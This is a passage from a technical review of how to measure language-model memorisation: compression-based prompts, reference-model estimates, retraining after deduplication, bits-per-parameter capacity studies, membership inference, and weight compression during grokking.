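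Their controls are more informative. When they changed at most two words in each quotation, only 3 of the 95 altered versions counted as memorised. For 94 of the 95, a prompt that GCG had optimised for the altered version made the model output the original. This is good evidence that the model had stored the exact wording. They also tested 1,000 random strings and found no prompt that reproduced any of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues did find prompts for random strings, though much longer ones, so this result partly reflects the limits of the search. Neither control uses the kind of new quotations that Cooper and colleagues ask for.

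A text has a shorter description if many prompts produce it, but each doubling of the number of prompts saves only one bit. Suppose N different prompts of k tokens produce a text. There are 50,000ᵏ prompts of that length, so at most 50,000ᵏ / N texts can have at least N such prompts. We could list those texts in a fixed order and specify ours by its position, which takes 15.6k − log₂ N bits. Five prompts therefore save 2.3 bits compared with one, and it would take 50,000 prompts to save as much as shortening the prompt by one token.

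A low count doesn't show that the text is absent either. Dang and Mohaisen tested the chat version of Llama 2 with and without its chat template, the fixed markers that normally surround a user's message. They counted 89.5% of the quotations as memorised without the template but only 20% with it, although the weights were the same. They suggest that auditors test such models without the template.

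### Prompts made of numbers

GCG is slow partly because it has to choose among whole tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a researcher with access to the model can supply such a list directly, even if it matches no token in the vocabulary. These lists, called soft prompts, can be adjusted by small amounts, so ordinary gradient methods can optimise them much more efficiently.

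Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the adversarial sparsity ratio, a substitute for the ACR that takes less computation, in *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*. They look for a sparse soft prompt (one whose numbers are mostly zero) that makes the model produce the text. They report that the measure separates memorised from non-memorised content, within one model and between models.

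The prompts must be sparse because an ordinary soft prompt can hold far too much information. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, a soft token consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold 32,768 bits, compared with 15.6 for a token from the vocabulary. That is more than enough to encode a page of text that the model has never seen. In a sparse prompt, each nonzero number takes 27 bits, 16 for its value and 11 for its position. Three such numbers could hold the 80 bits of an unseen 20-token sentence, so the threshold for this ratio needs matched controls as much as the threshold for the ACR does.

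Feng and colleagues also report that their measure captures memorisation of the knowledge behind a text as well as its exact words. That may be useful to someone checking whether a model still contains knowledge of a dangerous subject. In a copyright case it could be a disadvantage, since a model that learned a book's facts from other sources might also score highly.

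## How is memorised text told apart from text the model could work out?

To tell whether a model stored a text or can predict it from what it learned elsewhere, Morris and colleagues use a second language model as the baseline. Gzip can't serve as this baseline because it has no built-in information about English.

Let M be the audited model, R the reference model and x the text. The unintended memorisation of x in M is

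K(x | R) − K(x | R, M).

The program that outputs x may read R's weights in the first term and both models' weights in the second. The difference is the number of bits about x that M adds to what R provides. M and x usually share more information than this, for example about English spelling, and Morris and colleagues count the rest as generalisation.

The simpler difference K(x | R) − K(x | M) would only show which model suits the text better, and it would be negative whenever R suited it better. A program that can read both models can ignore M, so K(x | R, M) is never more than a small constant above K(x | R). The definition, K(x | R) − K(x | R, M), therefore can't give a result much below zero.

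### Estimating it from two code lengths

No program can compute either term, so Morris and colleagues replace both with code lengths. For K(x | R) they use −log₂ p_R(x), the code length under the reference model. For K(x | R, M) they use

−log₂ max{p_R(x), p_M(x)}.

An encoder that has both models can send whichever code is shorter, plus one bit identifying the model for the decoder. The estimate is therefore how many bits shorter M's code is than R's, or zero if M's code is longer.

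Here is the calculation for two short sentences, with invented code lengths.

| Part of the text | Bits under R | Bits under M | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries for the bakery go to the side door. | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| The code is | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 28561. | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Whole text | 63 | 44 | 19 |

The estimate is 19 bits, and 16 of them come from the door code. In a comparison with zlib, those 16 bits would be hard to detect among the hundreds of extra bits zlib uses to encode ordinary English. Subtraction works here because R predicts ordinary English well.

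*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) splits the saving token by token in the same way. The split is exact if the two models divide the text into compatible tokens; otherwise, an auditor can only compare totals. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the tokeniser, the separators and any truncation are part of the code, so the auditor has to fix them in advance. It also treats the decoder as part of the agreed programming language, which keeps the decoder's length from outweighing that of a short text.

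The other three bits show only that M is slightly better than R at predicting everyday prose. This advantage hardly matters for two sentences, but it adds up over a book. At 0.05 bits per token, it comes to 5,000 bits over 100,000 tokens, even if M never trained on the book. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* warns that such a saving can come from a better fit to reusable patterns, from exposure to the particular text, or from both, so it does not by itself measure unintended memorisation.

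### Subtracting one upper bound from another

Both code lengths are upper bounds, and either can be too high.

The door code, 28561, is 13⁴. R uses 17 bits to encode it, about as many as five random digits take, but a program could specify a small power like this in perhaps 10 bits. That would reduce K(x | R) to 56 bits. If 44 bits is right for the two models together, M would then contribute 12 bits rather than 19.

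The estimate can also be too low. Suppose another audited model has memorised the door code but is bad at ordinary prose, so it needs 62 bits for the words and 1 for the number. Its total is 63 bits, the same as R's, so the estimate is zero. But an encoder could use R for the words (46 bits) and switch to the audited model for the number (1 bit), using 4 more bits to mark where it switches. This takes 51 bits, so the audited model contributed at least 12 bits that the estimate missed, if 63 bits is the right length for R alone.

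If R's code is a bits longer than K(x | R), and the shorter of the two models' codes is b bits longer than K(x | R, M), the estimate is off by a − b bits. The auditor doesn't know a or b, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The table shows what a proof would need.

| Claim | Upper bound needed | Lower bound needed |
|---|---|---|
| M stores many bits about the text | on the bits needed with both models | on the bits needed with R alone |
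| M stores few bits about the text | on the bits needed with R alone | on the bits needed with both models |

Code lengths provide everything in the middle column and nothing in the last one. To prove that M stored a text, we would have to show that no clever program could produce it from R alone. Ruling out storage would mean showing that no clever program could extract the text from the two models together. This is easy only when R's code for the text is very short. M's unintended memorisation of the text must then be small too, because it can't exceed the number of bits needed to encode the text with R alone.

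Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* when they estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. One of their methods adds up the code lengths of the training data during training, then subtracts the data's code length under the finished network. They note that both quantities are only upper bounds, so their difference is not an upper bound on the network's complexity.

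We can find the missing lower bound on code length when we know the source of the text. If a source produces x with probability P(x), any code fixed before x is drawn has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being more than k bits shorter than −log₂ P(x). *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to a known grammar, where perfect knowledge of the grammar shortens a string's code by 14.51 bits relative to a naive model. If a trained model consistently saves more than that on its training strings, better knowledge of the grammar can't explain the extra saving, which the paper attributes to memorised examples.

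Suppose a grammar generates 1,000 equally likely strings. Encoding each one takes about 10 bits using the grammar's true probabilities. A model that has memorised which 250 of them were in its training data can encode each of those in 8 bits. The extra saving of two bits per string is information about the training set, and to achieve it the model must assign lower probabilities to the other 750 strings. This comparison requires the true probabilities, which no one can write down for English prose, so it works only for artificial text.

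### Powers, counting and π

Morris and colleagues use 2¹⁰⁰ as an example of an output that a model could produce without having memorised it. The number is 1267650600228229401496703205376, and its 31 digits take 103 bits to encode if we treat them as random. If the reference model R can do the multiplication, K(x | R) is low and M can barely shorten the description further. If R can't, the memorisation estimate is about 100 bits for any M that gets the answer right, whether M calculates it or recalls it.

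An auditor could distinguish the two by testing M on less famous powers of similar length, such as 7³⁵. A model that can calculate should need about as few bits for these as for 2¹⁰⁰, while one that has only memorised 2¹⁰⁰ from web pages should need about 100 bits for each. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports a similar check on a small model. When trained on sums with random answers, the model took 1,000 passes through the data to get 87.8% of them right, far more than it took to learn real addition or multiplication, and its accuracy on new examples did not improve.

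The numbers from 1 to 1,000, separated by spaces, take up 3,892 characters, or 31,136 bits. The Python command `print(*range(1,1001))` prints them and takes up only 168 bits. So a model can have at most about 168 bits of unintended memorisation of this text, even if it stores the whole list as a table. The definition of unintended memorisation therefore doesn't need the exception that Schwarzschild and colleagues had to make for such texts.

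A short program can calculate the digits of π, but predicting each digit from the earlier ones doesn't work. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) measured how many bits per digit a sequence model needs for four binary sequences with known generators. The number fell to 0.04 for the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, in which each term depends in a simple way on the binary digits of its position. It settled at 0.28 for a sequence that marks the prime numbers, and stayed at one for the binary digits of π, the same as for coin flips.

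Suppose that M has memorised the first 1,000 decimal digits of π and encodes them in 50 bits, while R never trained on them and needs 3,322 bits. The estimated unintended memorisation is the difference, 3,272 bits. But a program of about 1,200 bits can calculate the digits, so K(x | R) is at most about 1,200 bits, and the unintended memorisation, as defined, can't exceed that either. For a million digits, the estimate could exceed three million bits, while the upper bound from the definition would barely increase.

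The estimate is far from the quantity it is supposed to measure, but it describes M better than that quantity does. M almost certainly has a table of π's digits in its weights, since nothing in ordinary training would teach it an algorithm for computing them. We could check this by asking M to continue past the thousandth digit, where a table would run out but an algorithm would not.

This hardly matters for π, since anyone can look up the digits, but it would matter for a list of passwords. Suppose a company uses a pseudorandom generator and a secret 128-bit key to produce 10,000 passwords, each made of 12 letters and digits. The list looks like about 714,000 random bits, but the generator's code and the key describe all of it in little more than 10,000 bits. By the definition, a model that can recite every password has stored at most that much about them, even though an attacker without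 the key would learn about 714,000 bits from its output.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity gives these odd results because it puts no limit on how long a program may run, or on how someone would find it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for an observer whose computation is limited. They start with a source X that produces strings at random and a time limit T. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a string, and generate strings with those probabilities, within the time limit. Then they pick the program that minimises

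|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average code length of the source's strings under P. This is the two-part description length with a time limit. The length of the best program is the source's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can learn in the time available. The average code length under that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

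This gives a sensible answer for the password list, which comes out at about 714,000 bits, nearly all of them random. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a secure generator stretches a random key to n bits, the output's time-bounded entropy is almost n for any polynomial time limit, and its epiplexity is almost constant. The result depends on treating the key as random, so that the program has to be chosen before anyone knows the key. A time limit alone would not be enough, because the short program that contains the key also runs quickly.

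The digits of π are a single fixed string, so their time-bounded entropy depends on the time limit T. If T is long enough to calculate the digits, the entropy is zero. If it isn't, the program can either store the digits or treat them as random, and the total description length is about the same.

An experiment with cellular automata shows that the length of the program that generates data is a poor guide to whether a language model can predict it. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Each update sets every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The programs for the different update rules are about equally short, but the models learned rule 15 quickly, made slow but continuing progress on rule 54 and made none on rule 30. If a model encoded one particular result of rule 30 in a few bits, memorisation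 would be the natural explanation, even though a tiny program can calculate that result from the starting row.

This suggests replacing K in the definition of unintended memorisation with a time-limited quantity, and setting the limit near the amount of computation that M performs on the text. Finzi and colleagues define versions of their measures that are conditional on a given model, though for a different purpose, choosing training data. The problem of lower bounds would remain, because in practice the estimates come from whichever networks the researchers have trained, and a better network could lower them.

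### Deleting texts and training again

Deleting a text from the training data and training a new model on the rest seems to produce the ideal reference model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this for many thousands of texts at once in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

Researchers trained models of four sizes, all with GPT-2's design, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights passed this test on 151,598 documents. They then deleted these 50-token texts from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

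They used four deletion rules. The mildest removed only exact copies of the 50-token texts. The stricter ones removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the texts. The last column below gives the share of the deleted texts that the new model with 1.6 billion weights could still complete.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Training data deleted | Texts still completed |
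|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After the researchers deleted every exact copy, the new model still completed about 60,700 of the texts word for word. Results for other model sizes were similar, although the smallest model still completed 48% with the mildest rule.

Near-duplicates explain much of this. Liu and colleagues picked six of these texts at random, two for each rule except the strictest, and searched the training data for passages fewer than 20 edits away from each. All six had some. One text was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which also appeared with small differences such as "where in" for "wherein". Another was an advertisement from an essay-writing service, which used the same wording on many pages with a different essay title each time. The new model could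 learn the wording from the other pages and copy the title from the prompt.

Under the 20-token rule, the data can also still contain runs of 19 tokens from a text, and a model may be able to piece these together.

Most texts that survived the 5-token rule were patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a row of hyphens. Liu and colleagues checked this by testing whether GPT-2 and a model trained on separate web pages could complete the surviving texts, and by having Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each text continued a pattern. On all three measures, the share of predictable texts rose as the rule became stricter. However, one surviving text was a list of the first US presidents with their years in office, and no pattern gives a date such as the year Jefferson left office. The model had probably learned the dates from pages that presented them differently, so it had memorised the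 facts but not that wording.

The researchers found no text that a model had completed through what they would call creative generalisation. Their largest model had 2.8 billion weights, and much larger models may be able to work out more text.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and trained existing models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. Some versions had tokens replaced at regular or random intervals, and others had letters randomly switched between upper and lower case. Even a model with 500 million weights learned to reproduce a text exactly from versions in which about half the tokens were random.

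None of those versions shared a long run of tokens with the original, so a search for overlaps would indicate that the model had never trained on the text. But the versions together determine the text completely, and the trained model encodes it in far fewer bits than before. Measuring unintended memorisation against the model before this training would show that the model had stored the text.

Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes a hypothetical lawsuit in which an author sues a developer and gets access to ten trillion tokens of training data. A text search can find exact copies, but the two sides would still have to agree on whether paraphrases, translations and copies with different capitalisation count as inclusion.

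### Choosing the reference model

The retrained model would be a poor reference for the 40% of texts that stayed memorised after their exact copies were deleted. For example, it probably encodes the Sixth Amendment about as briefly as the original model does, because so many near-copies remained in the training data. The estimate measures only what the deleted copies added, so it would be close to zero even though both models have memorised the wording.

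The next table shows how the choice of reference changes the estimate for one passage of 100 tokens (about 430 characters) that M encodes in 60 bits. All the bit counts except gzip's are invented.

| Reference model | Bits under the reference | Estimated unintended memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 1,655 | 1,595 |
| A small language model that never trained on the passage | 550 | 490 |
| A model like M that never trained on it | 400 | 340 |
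| A model like M that has memorised it too | 60 | 0 |

A weak reference model makes the estimate of how much M has stored too high, because the estimate also counts general knowledge of English that the reference lacks. But the estimate is too low if the reference was trained on the passage. Both errors can be large, and neither can be detected from the estimate alone.

In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger dataset that included the texts they were testing. This may have little effect on the estimate for a passage that occurs once in a huge collection, since the reference model probably retains little about it. For a famous speech or a popular novel, the reference model may have memorised as much as the audited model, and the estimate would miss that memorisation.

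A reference model trained before the text was published can't have stored it, but it also lacks newer names and events. If a news article mentions a recently elected minister, the older model may need 20 bits to encode a name that any current model encodes in 2. The estimate of memorisation would then include 18 bits that reflect general knowledge of current affairs. Matched controls can reduce this error if the auditor can find articles from the same month that M didn't train on.

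Part of the difficulty is conceptual. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, notes that there is no clear line between memorisation and generalisation. Where the line falls depends on the choice of reference model. For the same audited model, the presidents' dates count as common knowledge if the reference was trained on the general web, but as unintended memorisation if the reference was trained only on novels.

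### The price of a counterfactual

The reference in the table's third row, a model like M that never trained on the passage, is the hardest to get. Chiyuan Zhang's counterfactual definition averages over many such models so that chance differences between training runs cancel out. Morris and colleagues describe Zhang's definition as a special case of their own.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training a model with 1.6 billion weights once took the equivalent of eight days on a single H100, an Nvidia AI processor. Training four hundred such models would take almost nine years on one processor. If each model trains on a random half of the data, about half of them will have trained on any given text, so the same four hundred can be used for every text in the collection.

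The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. At the same efficiency, retraining a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens once would take about 156,000 processor-days, or five months on a thousand processors. It would also require the complete training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

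## How many bits of its training data can a model hold?

A model's capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that it can hold. Measuring capacity on English text is as hard as estimating how much a model has stored about a single text, because nobody knows how many bits it takes to encode the text without the model. Morris and colleagues therefore measured capacity on random strings, for which that number is known in advance.

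### Filling a model with random strings

Suppose that each string has 64 tokens and that each token is a random choice from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then takes 11 bits and a string takes 704. There is no grammar to learn, so if a trained model M encodes its training strings in fewer bits, it must have stored something about them. The total for N strings is the sum of the individual savings,

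Σ (704 + log₂ p_M(xᵢ)).

The next table follows an imaginary model with 200,000 weights that can hold 3.6 bits in each, or 720,000 bits in all.

| Strings in the training data | Bits in the data | Bits saved in total | Average code length per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 352,000 | 347,500 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 704,000 | 694,000 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 3,520,000 | 720,000 | 560 |
| 50,000 | 35,200,000 | 720,000 | 690 |

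In the first two rows, the model has stored every string. The code lengths don't reach zero because the model must divide a probability of 1 among N equally common strings, so specifying one of them still takes log₂ N bits. In the last two rows, the model has reached its capacity. Adding more strings no longer raises the total number of bits it stores, so it stores fewer bits per string.

Morris and colleagues ran this experiment on small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The total levelled off at a value proportional to the number of parameters (weights), about 3.6 bits per parameter. The mean was 3.51 for models with 16-bit weights (bf16) and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights (fp32), so doubling the space for each weight increased capacity by only 9%. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of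 3.6 and covers models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Those trained on random strings were at the small end of that range.

These savings are good evidence of storage, since random strings almost never have a short description. But the plateau depends on how well the training worked, so better training might store more in the same weights.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to two-layer transformers that had to learn a random label for each short input. They measured a much lower value, about 0.785 bits per parameter.

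In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but they estimate only about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for twelve-layer ones. They made some sequences much more common than others, so the rarest sequence appeared only about 40 times in the training of the twelve-layer models.

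Their count is also rougher, because it credits a model with all 100 bits of a sequence once the model predicts 90% of them correctly, and with none before that. Identifying which ten of the 100 bits are wrong takes about 44 bits, so the model's predictions save only about 56 bits on a sequence that just passes. The estimate is too high for such sequences, but it leaves out everything the model has stored about sequences below the cutoff.

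The figure of 3.6 therefore applies to particular models and a particular training procedure, and may not hold for every transformer.

### Two bits of knowledge per parameter

A model can store a fact without storing any one sentence that states it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and wrote these facts out in English. In their main dataset, they chose new sentence templates and a new order each time a person appeared, so memorising the wording of one version would have helped little in predicting the next.

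They counted the bits in the facts rather than in the sentences that state them. Their formula adds the bits needed to specify which names occur, the bits for each person's values, and the bits needed to list the possible values. If there are 300 possible universities, for example, a person's university takes about 8.2 bits (log₂ 300). From a trained model's accuracy, they then calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This lower bound holds because they generated the facts at random, so no program could have worked them out.

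Models of many sizes and shapes held about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, GPT-2 models held about 1 bit per parameter. The largest reported run with 1,000 appearances used 10 million biographies and took 8.5 days on 64 processors.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter don't show that facts take up more room than random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the English in which the facts appeared, and the count leaves that out. Models trained on random strings had nothing else to learn. The tests also measure different abilities. A model that has stored a string only has to continue it correctly, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could use the facts in new ways, such as answering a question about someone's birthday. They say this "isn't word-by-word memorization". A publisher who suspects that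 a model contains a novel would care about word-for-word storage, but someone whose address is in the training data would care about both kinds.

Models also store less useful knowledge when the training data contains a lot of junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, models held about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 appearances of each fact. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. Ordinary training collections contain much text that competes for space in this way, so a model trained on one may store far less of a given kind of fact than the 2-bit figure suggests.

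Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they tuned their training too little and stopped too early. With a fixed number of training steps, each item also appears less often as the dataset grows. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 passes through the data. They searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

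This comparison leaves out most of the model's parameters, which makes the result look far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter. Each person or place had its own token, and the model stores a list of parameters for every token in a table. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The narrowest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside the token table. If those held all the facts, each would have to store about 150 bits, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. The table had another 316,000 parameters, and including them brings the figure down to 2.18 bits per parameter.

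For the six largest datasets, Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter when they count every parameter, with signs of levelling off. Their careful tuning improved the results a great deal, but the final figure is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's.

| Work | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
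| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences, some much rarer than others | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied English, 1,000 appearances | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 appearances | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | 2.04 to 2.19 |

All of these models are small by current standards. Applying the figures to a model with 8 billion parameters or more assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

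### Does memorisation come before generalisation?

A model trained on real text can learn general patterns as well as individual examples. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real text and measured their total unintended memorisation. It rose with the amount of data until it approached the capacity they had measured on random strings, then fell with still more data as the models began to generalise.

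The 2025 version describes this turning point as the start of "grokking", a term for generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training examples. *How much can language models memorize?* reports the same pattern without using the word in its summary. Dropping the word seems sensible, because the experiment compares models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking happens over time within one training run.

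*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (September 2026) follows code lengths through single training runs and disputes the idea that models memorise first. The training strings came from the artificial grammar with six categories of ten tokens each, for which perfect knowledge saves 14.51 bits per string. Early in training, in all three model sizes, the code lengths of training strings and unseen grammatical strings fell together towards the length that perfect knowledge of the grammar would give.

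Later in training, the results depended on model size. The smallest model stayed near the grammar's level for both kinds of string. The largest began to encode its training strings in fewer bits than the grammar's level, while its codes for unseen strings became much longer. By the end, it encoded almost every sampled training string in fewer bits than almost every unseen one.

A rough calculation shows that limited capacity can't explain this order. The training set used half of the 100,000 possible five-token combinations central to the grammar, and specifying which half takes about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model could hold about 7,000 bits and the largest about 700,000. The largest model had ample room to memorise the training set from the start, yet it learned the grammar first.

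But early memorisation offered little benefit in this experiment. There were a million equally common training strings, so a model that had memorised all of them would need 19.93 bits per string, only one bit fewer than a model that had learned just the grammar. On web pages, by contrast, memorising a distinctive paragraph can save hundreds of bits. The study is good evidence against a general rule that models use up their capacity for memorisation before they generalise, but it doesn't show that they generalise first on every kind of text.

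Song and Ye suggest that a model memorises or generalises depending on which it can learn faster, which could explain both results. They trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. For p = 113, the training answers would contain about 43,000 bits if they were random, so at 0.785 bits per parameter we might expect a model with more than about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. But for several primes, small models with more than enough capacity to memorise the answers learned the arithmetic without doing so first. Larger models memorised the answers first and generalised afterwards.

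Song and Ye then measured how long the same models took to memorise random labels. The number of passes through the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 f),

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. At a tenth of capacity this is about 37 passes, and at half it is about 3,100. Memorisation therefore becomes slow long before the model is full, which gives a small model time to find the rule. The size at which memorising became faster than generalising was correlated with the size at which models began to memorise first, though it didn't match exactly. This evidence comes from one type of arithmetic and very small models.

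### The size of the file is a strict limit

The plateau shows how much trained models have stored so far, so it doesn't rule out a model that holds more. But a model with P parameters of b bits each can't hold more than Pb bits of information, because that is the total size of its weights.

For random strings, the proof uses the same counting argument as the coin-flip example. Suppose the training data is n random bits. Given fixed decoding software, the weights and the model's code for the data together describe the data completely. The chance that n random bits have any description more than k bits shorter than n is below 1 in 2ᵏ. The weights take up Pb bits, so the code must almost always be at least n − Pb − k bits long, which saves at most Pb + k bits. The weights' bits count as part of the description because, unlike in the coin-flip example, the weights depend on the data.

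The limit also holds for ordinary text. If D is the whole training collection, one way to describe D is to give the weights M and then describe D with their help. So K(D) is at most Pb + K(D | M), apart from a small term for the software and for marking where the weights end. Rearranging gives

K(D) − K(D | M) ≤ Pb + a small term.

We can use this bound without knowing either complexity. Anyone can check it from the size of the file, so it is one of the few upper bounds on memorisation that an auditor can prove.

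The bound applies to the collection as a whole. If the same 200-bit notice appears on a million web pages, a model can store it once and save 200 bits on every page. The savings for the individual pages total 200 million bits, which can exceed the size of the weights because the total counts the same stored information a million times.

With 16-bit weights, Morris and colleagues' models used about 22% of the bits available in their weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger share by rounding the weights of trained models. Rounding to 8 bits preserved all 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so the models used a quarter of the available bits. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

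Some theoretical results seem to break the limit because they allow each parameter to hold many bits. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Takumi Kajitsuka and Issei Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can store N labels with a number of parameters that grows only about as fast as the square root of N. A million yes-or-no labels would then need on the order of 1,000 parameters. But there are 2^1,000,000 ways to label a million items, and each labelling needs different weights, so each parameter must hold about 1,000 bits on average. The paper therefore tracks bits per parameter as well as the number of parameters. The theorem is correct but of little use for predicting what a model with 16-bit weights can store.

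Capacity figures can also be used to estimate a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from what they know, cites earlier capacity studies for a theoretical link of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. If a model could be shown to know 2 trillion bits of random facts, 2 bits per parameter would suggest that it has a trillion parameters. This estimate assumes that the model is full and that its training resembled the capacity experiments. Without those assumptions, the result would prove only that a model with 16-bit weights has at least 125 billion parameters, because each weight can hold at most 16 bits.

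### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.0019 bits per training token. With 16-bit weights, the strict limit is 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which is 0.0085 bits per token.

A good language model might encode the training text at about 4 bits per token, or 60 trillion bits in total. The strict limit of 16 gigabytes is about 0.2% of that, so at least roughly 99.8% of the information in the training data is very likely missing from the weights. Proving that percentage would require a lower bound on the information in the data, and 60 trillion bits is an upper bound. The 16-gigabyte limit holds regardless of how far the data can be compressed.

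The low average makes it hard to tell whether an ordinary text was in the training data, a task known as membership inference. One common test checks whether the text's code is unusually short. Morris and colleagues ran such tests on models of many sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the test's success from the model's capacity relative to the size of the dataset. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were in the training data with the share of training texts that were flagged. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. When they trained larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were mostly within 1.5 percentage points of the measured scores.

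For the model with 8 billion parameters, the curve predicts a score close to guessing, because a document of 1,000 tokens gets on average about 2 bits of the model's capacity. The document's code is about 4,000 bits long, and differences in subject and style easily change that length by hundreds of bits, so a shift of 2 bits is too small to detect.

This prediction applies to typical texts, but a model need not divide its capacity equally among texts. The next table shows how few of the 28.8 billion bits a model would need to store particular items completely, assuming 4 bits per token for unseen prose.

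| Item | Bits needed | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit phone number | 33 | 1 in 870 million |
| Passage of 50 tokens | 200 | 1 in 144 million |
| Novel of 100,000 tokens | 400,000 | 1 in 72,000 |

The model could hold 720 whole novels in 1% of its capacity, and its average capacity would still be 0.0019 bits per training token. The extraction of most of a *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B shows how unevenly a model can divide its capacity among texts. A developer therefore can't answer a complaint about one book by pointing to the ratio of parameters to training data.

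Texts that appear often are more likely to take up a large share of a model's capacity, but models can also memorise rare texts. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences with new random ones halfway through training. The models' accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. They had become better at memorising in general. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once.

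Those models had been trained only on random sequences, so a language model may need more repetitions. They also lost the first set almost completely while learning the second, so a text stored after one appearance may be gone by the end of training.

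## Can memorisation be read from the description length of the weights?

The size of a model's file limits how much the model can have memorised, but a trained network may use only part of that space. Compressing the weights gives a better estimate of how much the network has stored. It may also help show what kind of information the weights hold, because storing examples one by one should take more bits than storing a rule that covers them all.

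### A lookup table and a formula

Take addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 sums of two numbers from 0 to 112, and each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.82, bits to encode. Suppose the training data contains 2,554 of these sums, about a fifth, and we want to send the answers to someone who already has the questions.

| Method | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, given the model | Total |
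|---|---|---|---|
| Send the answers directly | 0 | 17,400 | 17,400 |
| Send a lookup table | 17,400 | 0 | 17,400 |
| Send a formula | 160 | 0 | 160 |

The formula is the 20-character Python expression `lambda x,y:(x+y)%113`. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a lookup table removes all uncertainty about the data but takes up as many bits as it saves, so it compresses nothing. The table also cannot answer the other 10,215 sums, which the formula answers correctly.

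If a network answers all the training sums and we could compress it to far fewer than 17,400 bits, we would know that it doesn't store a separate, arbitrary answer for each sum. We learn less from a large compressed size, because the compressor may have missed a shorter description.

### Compressing networks during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers with one or two layers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. These tasks are known for producing grokking, or delayed generalisation.

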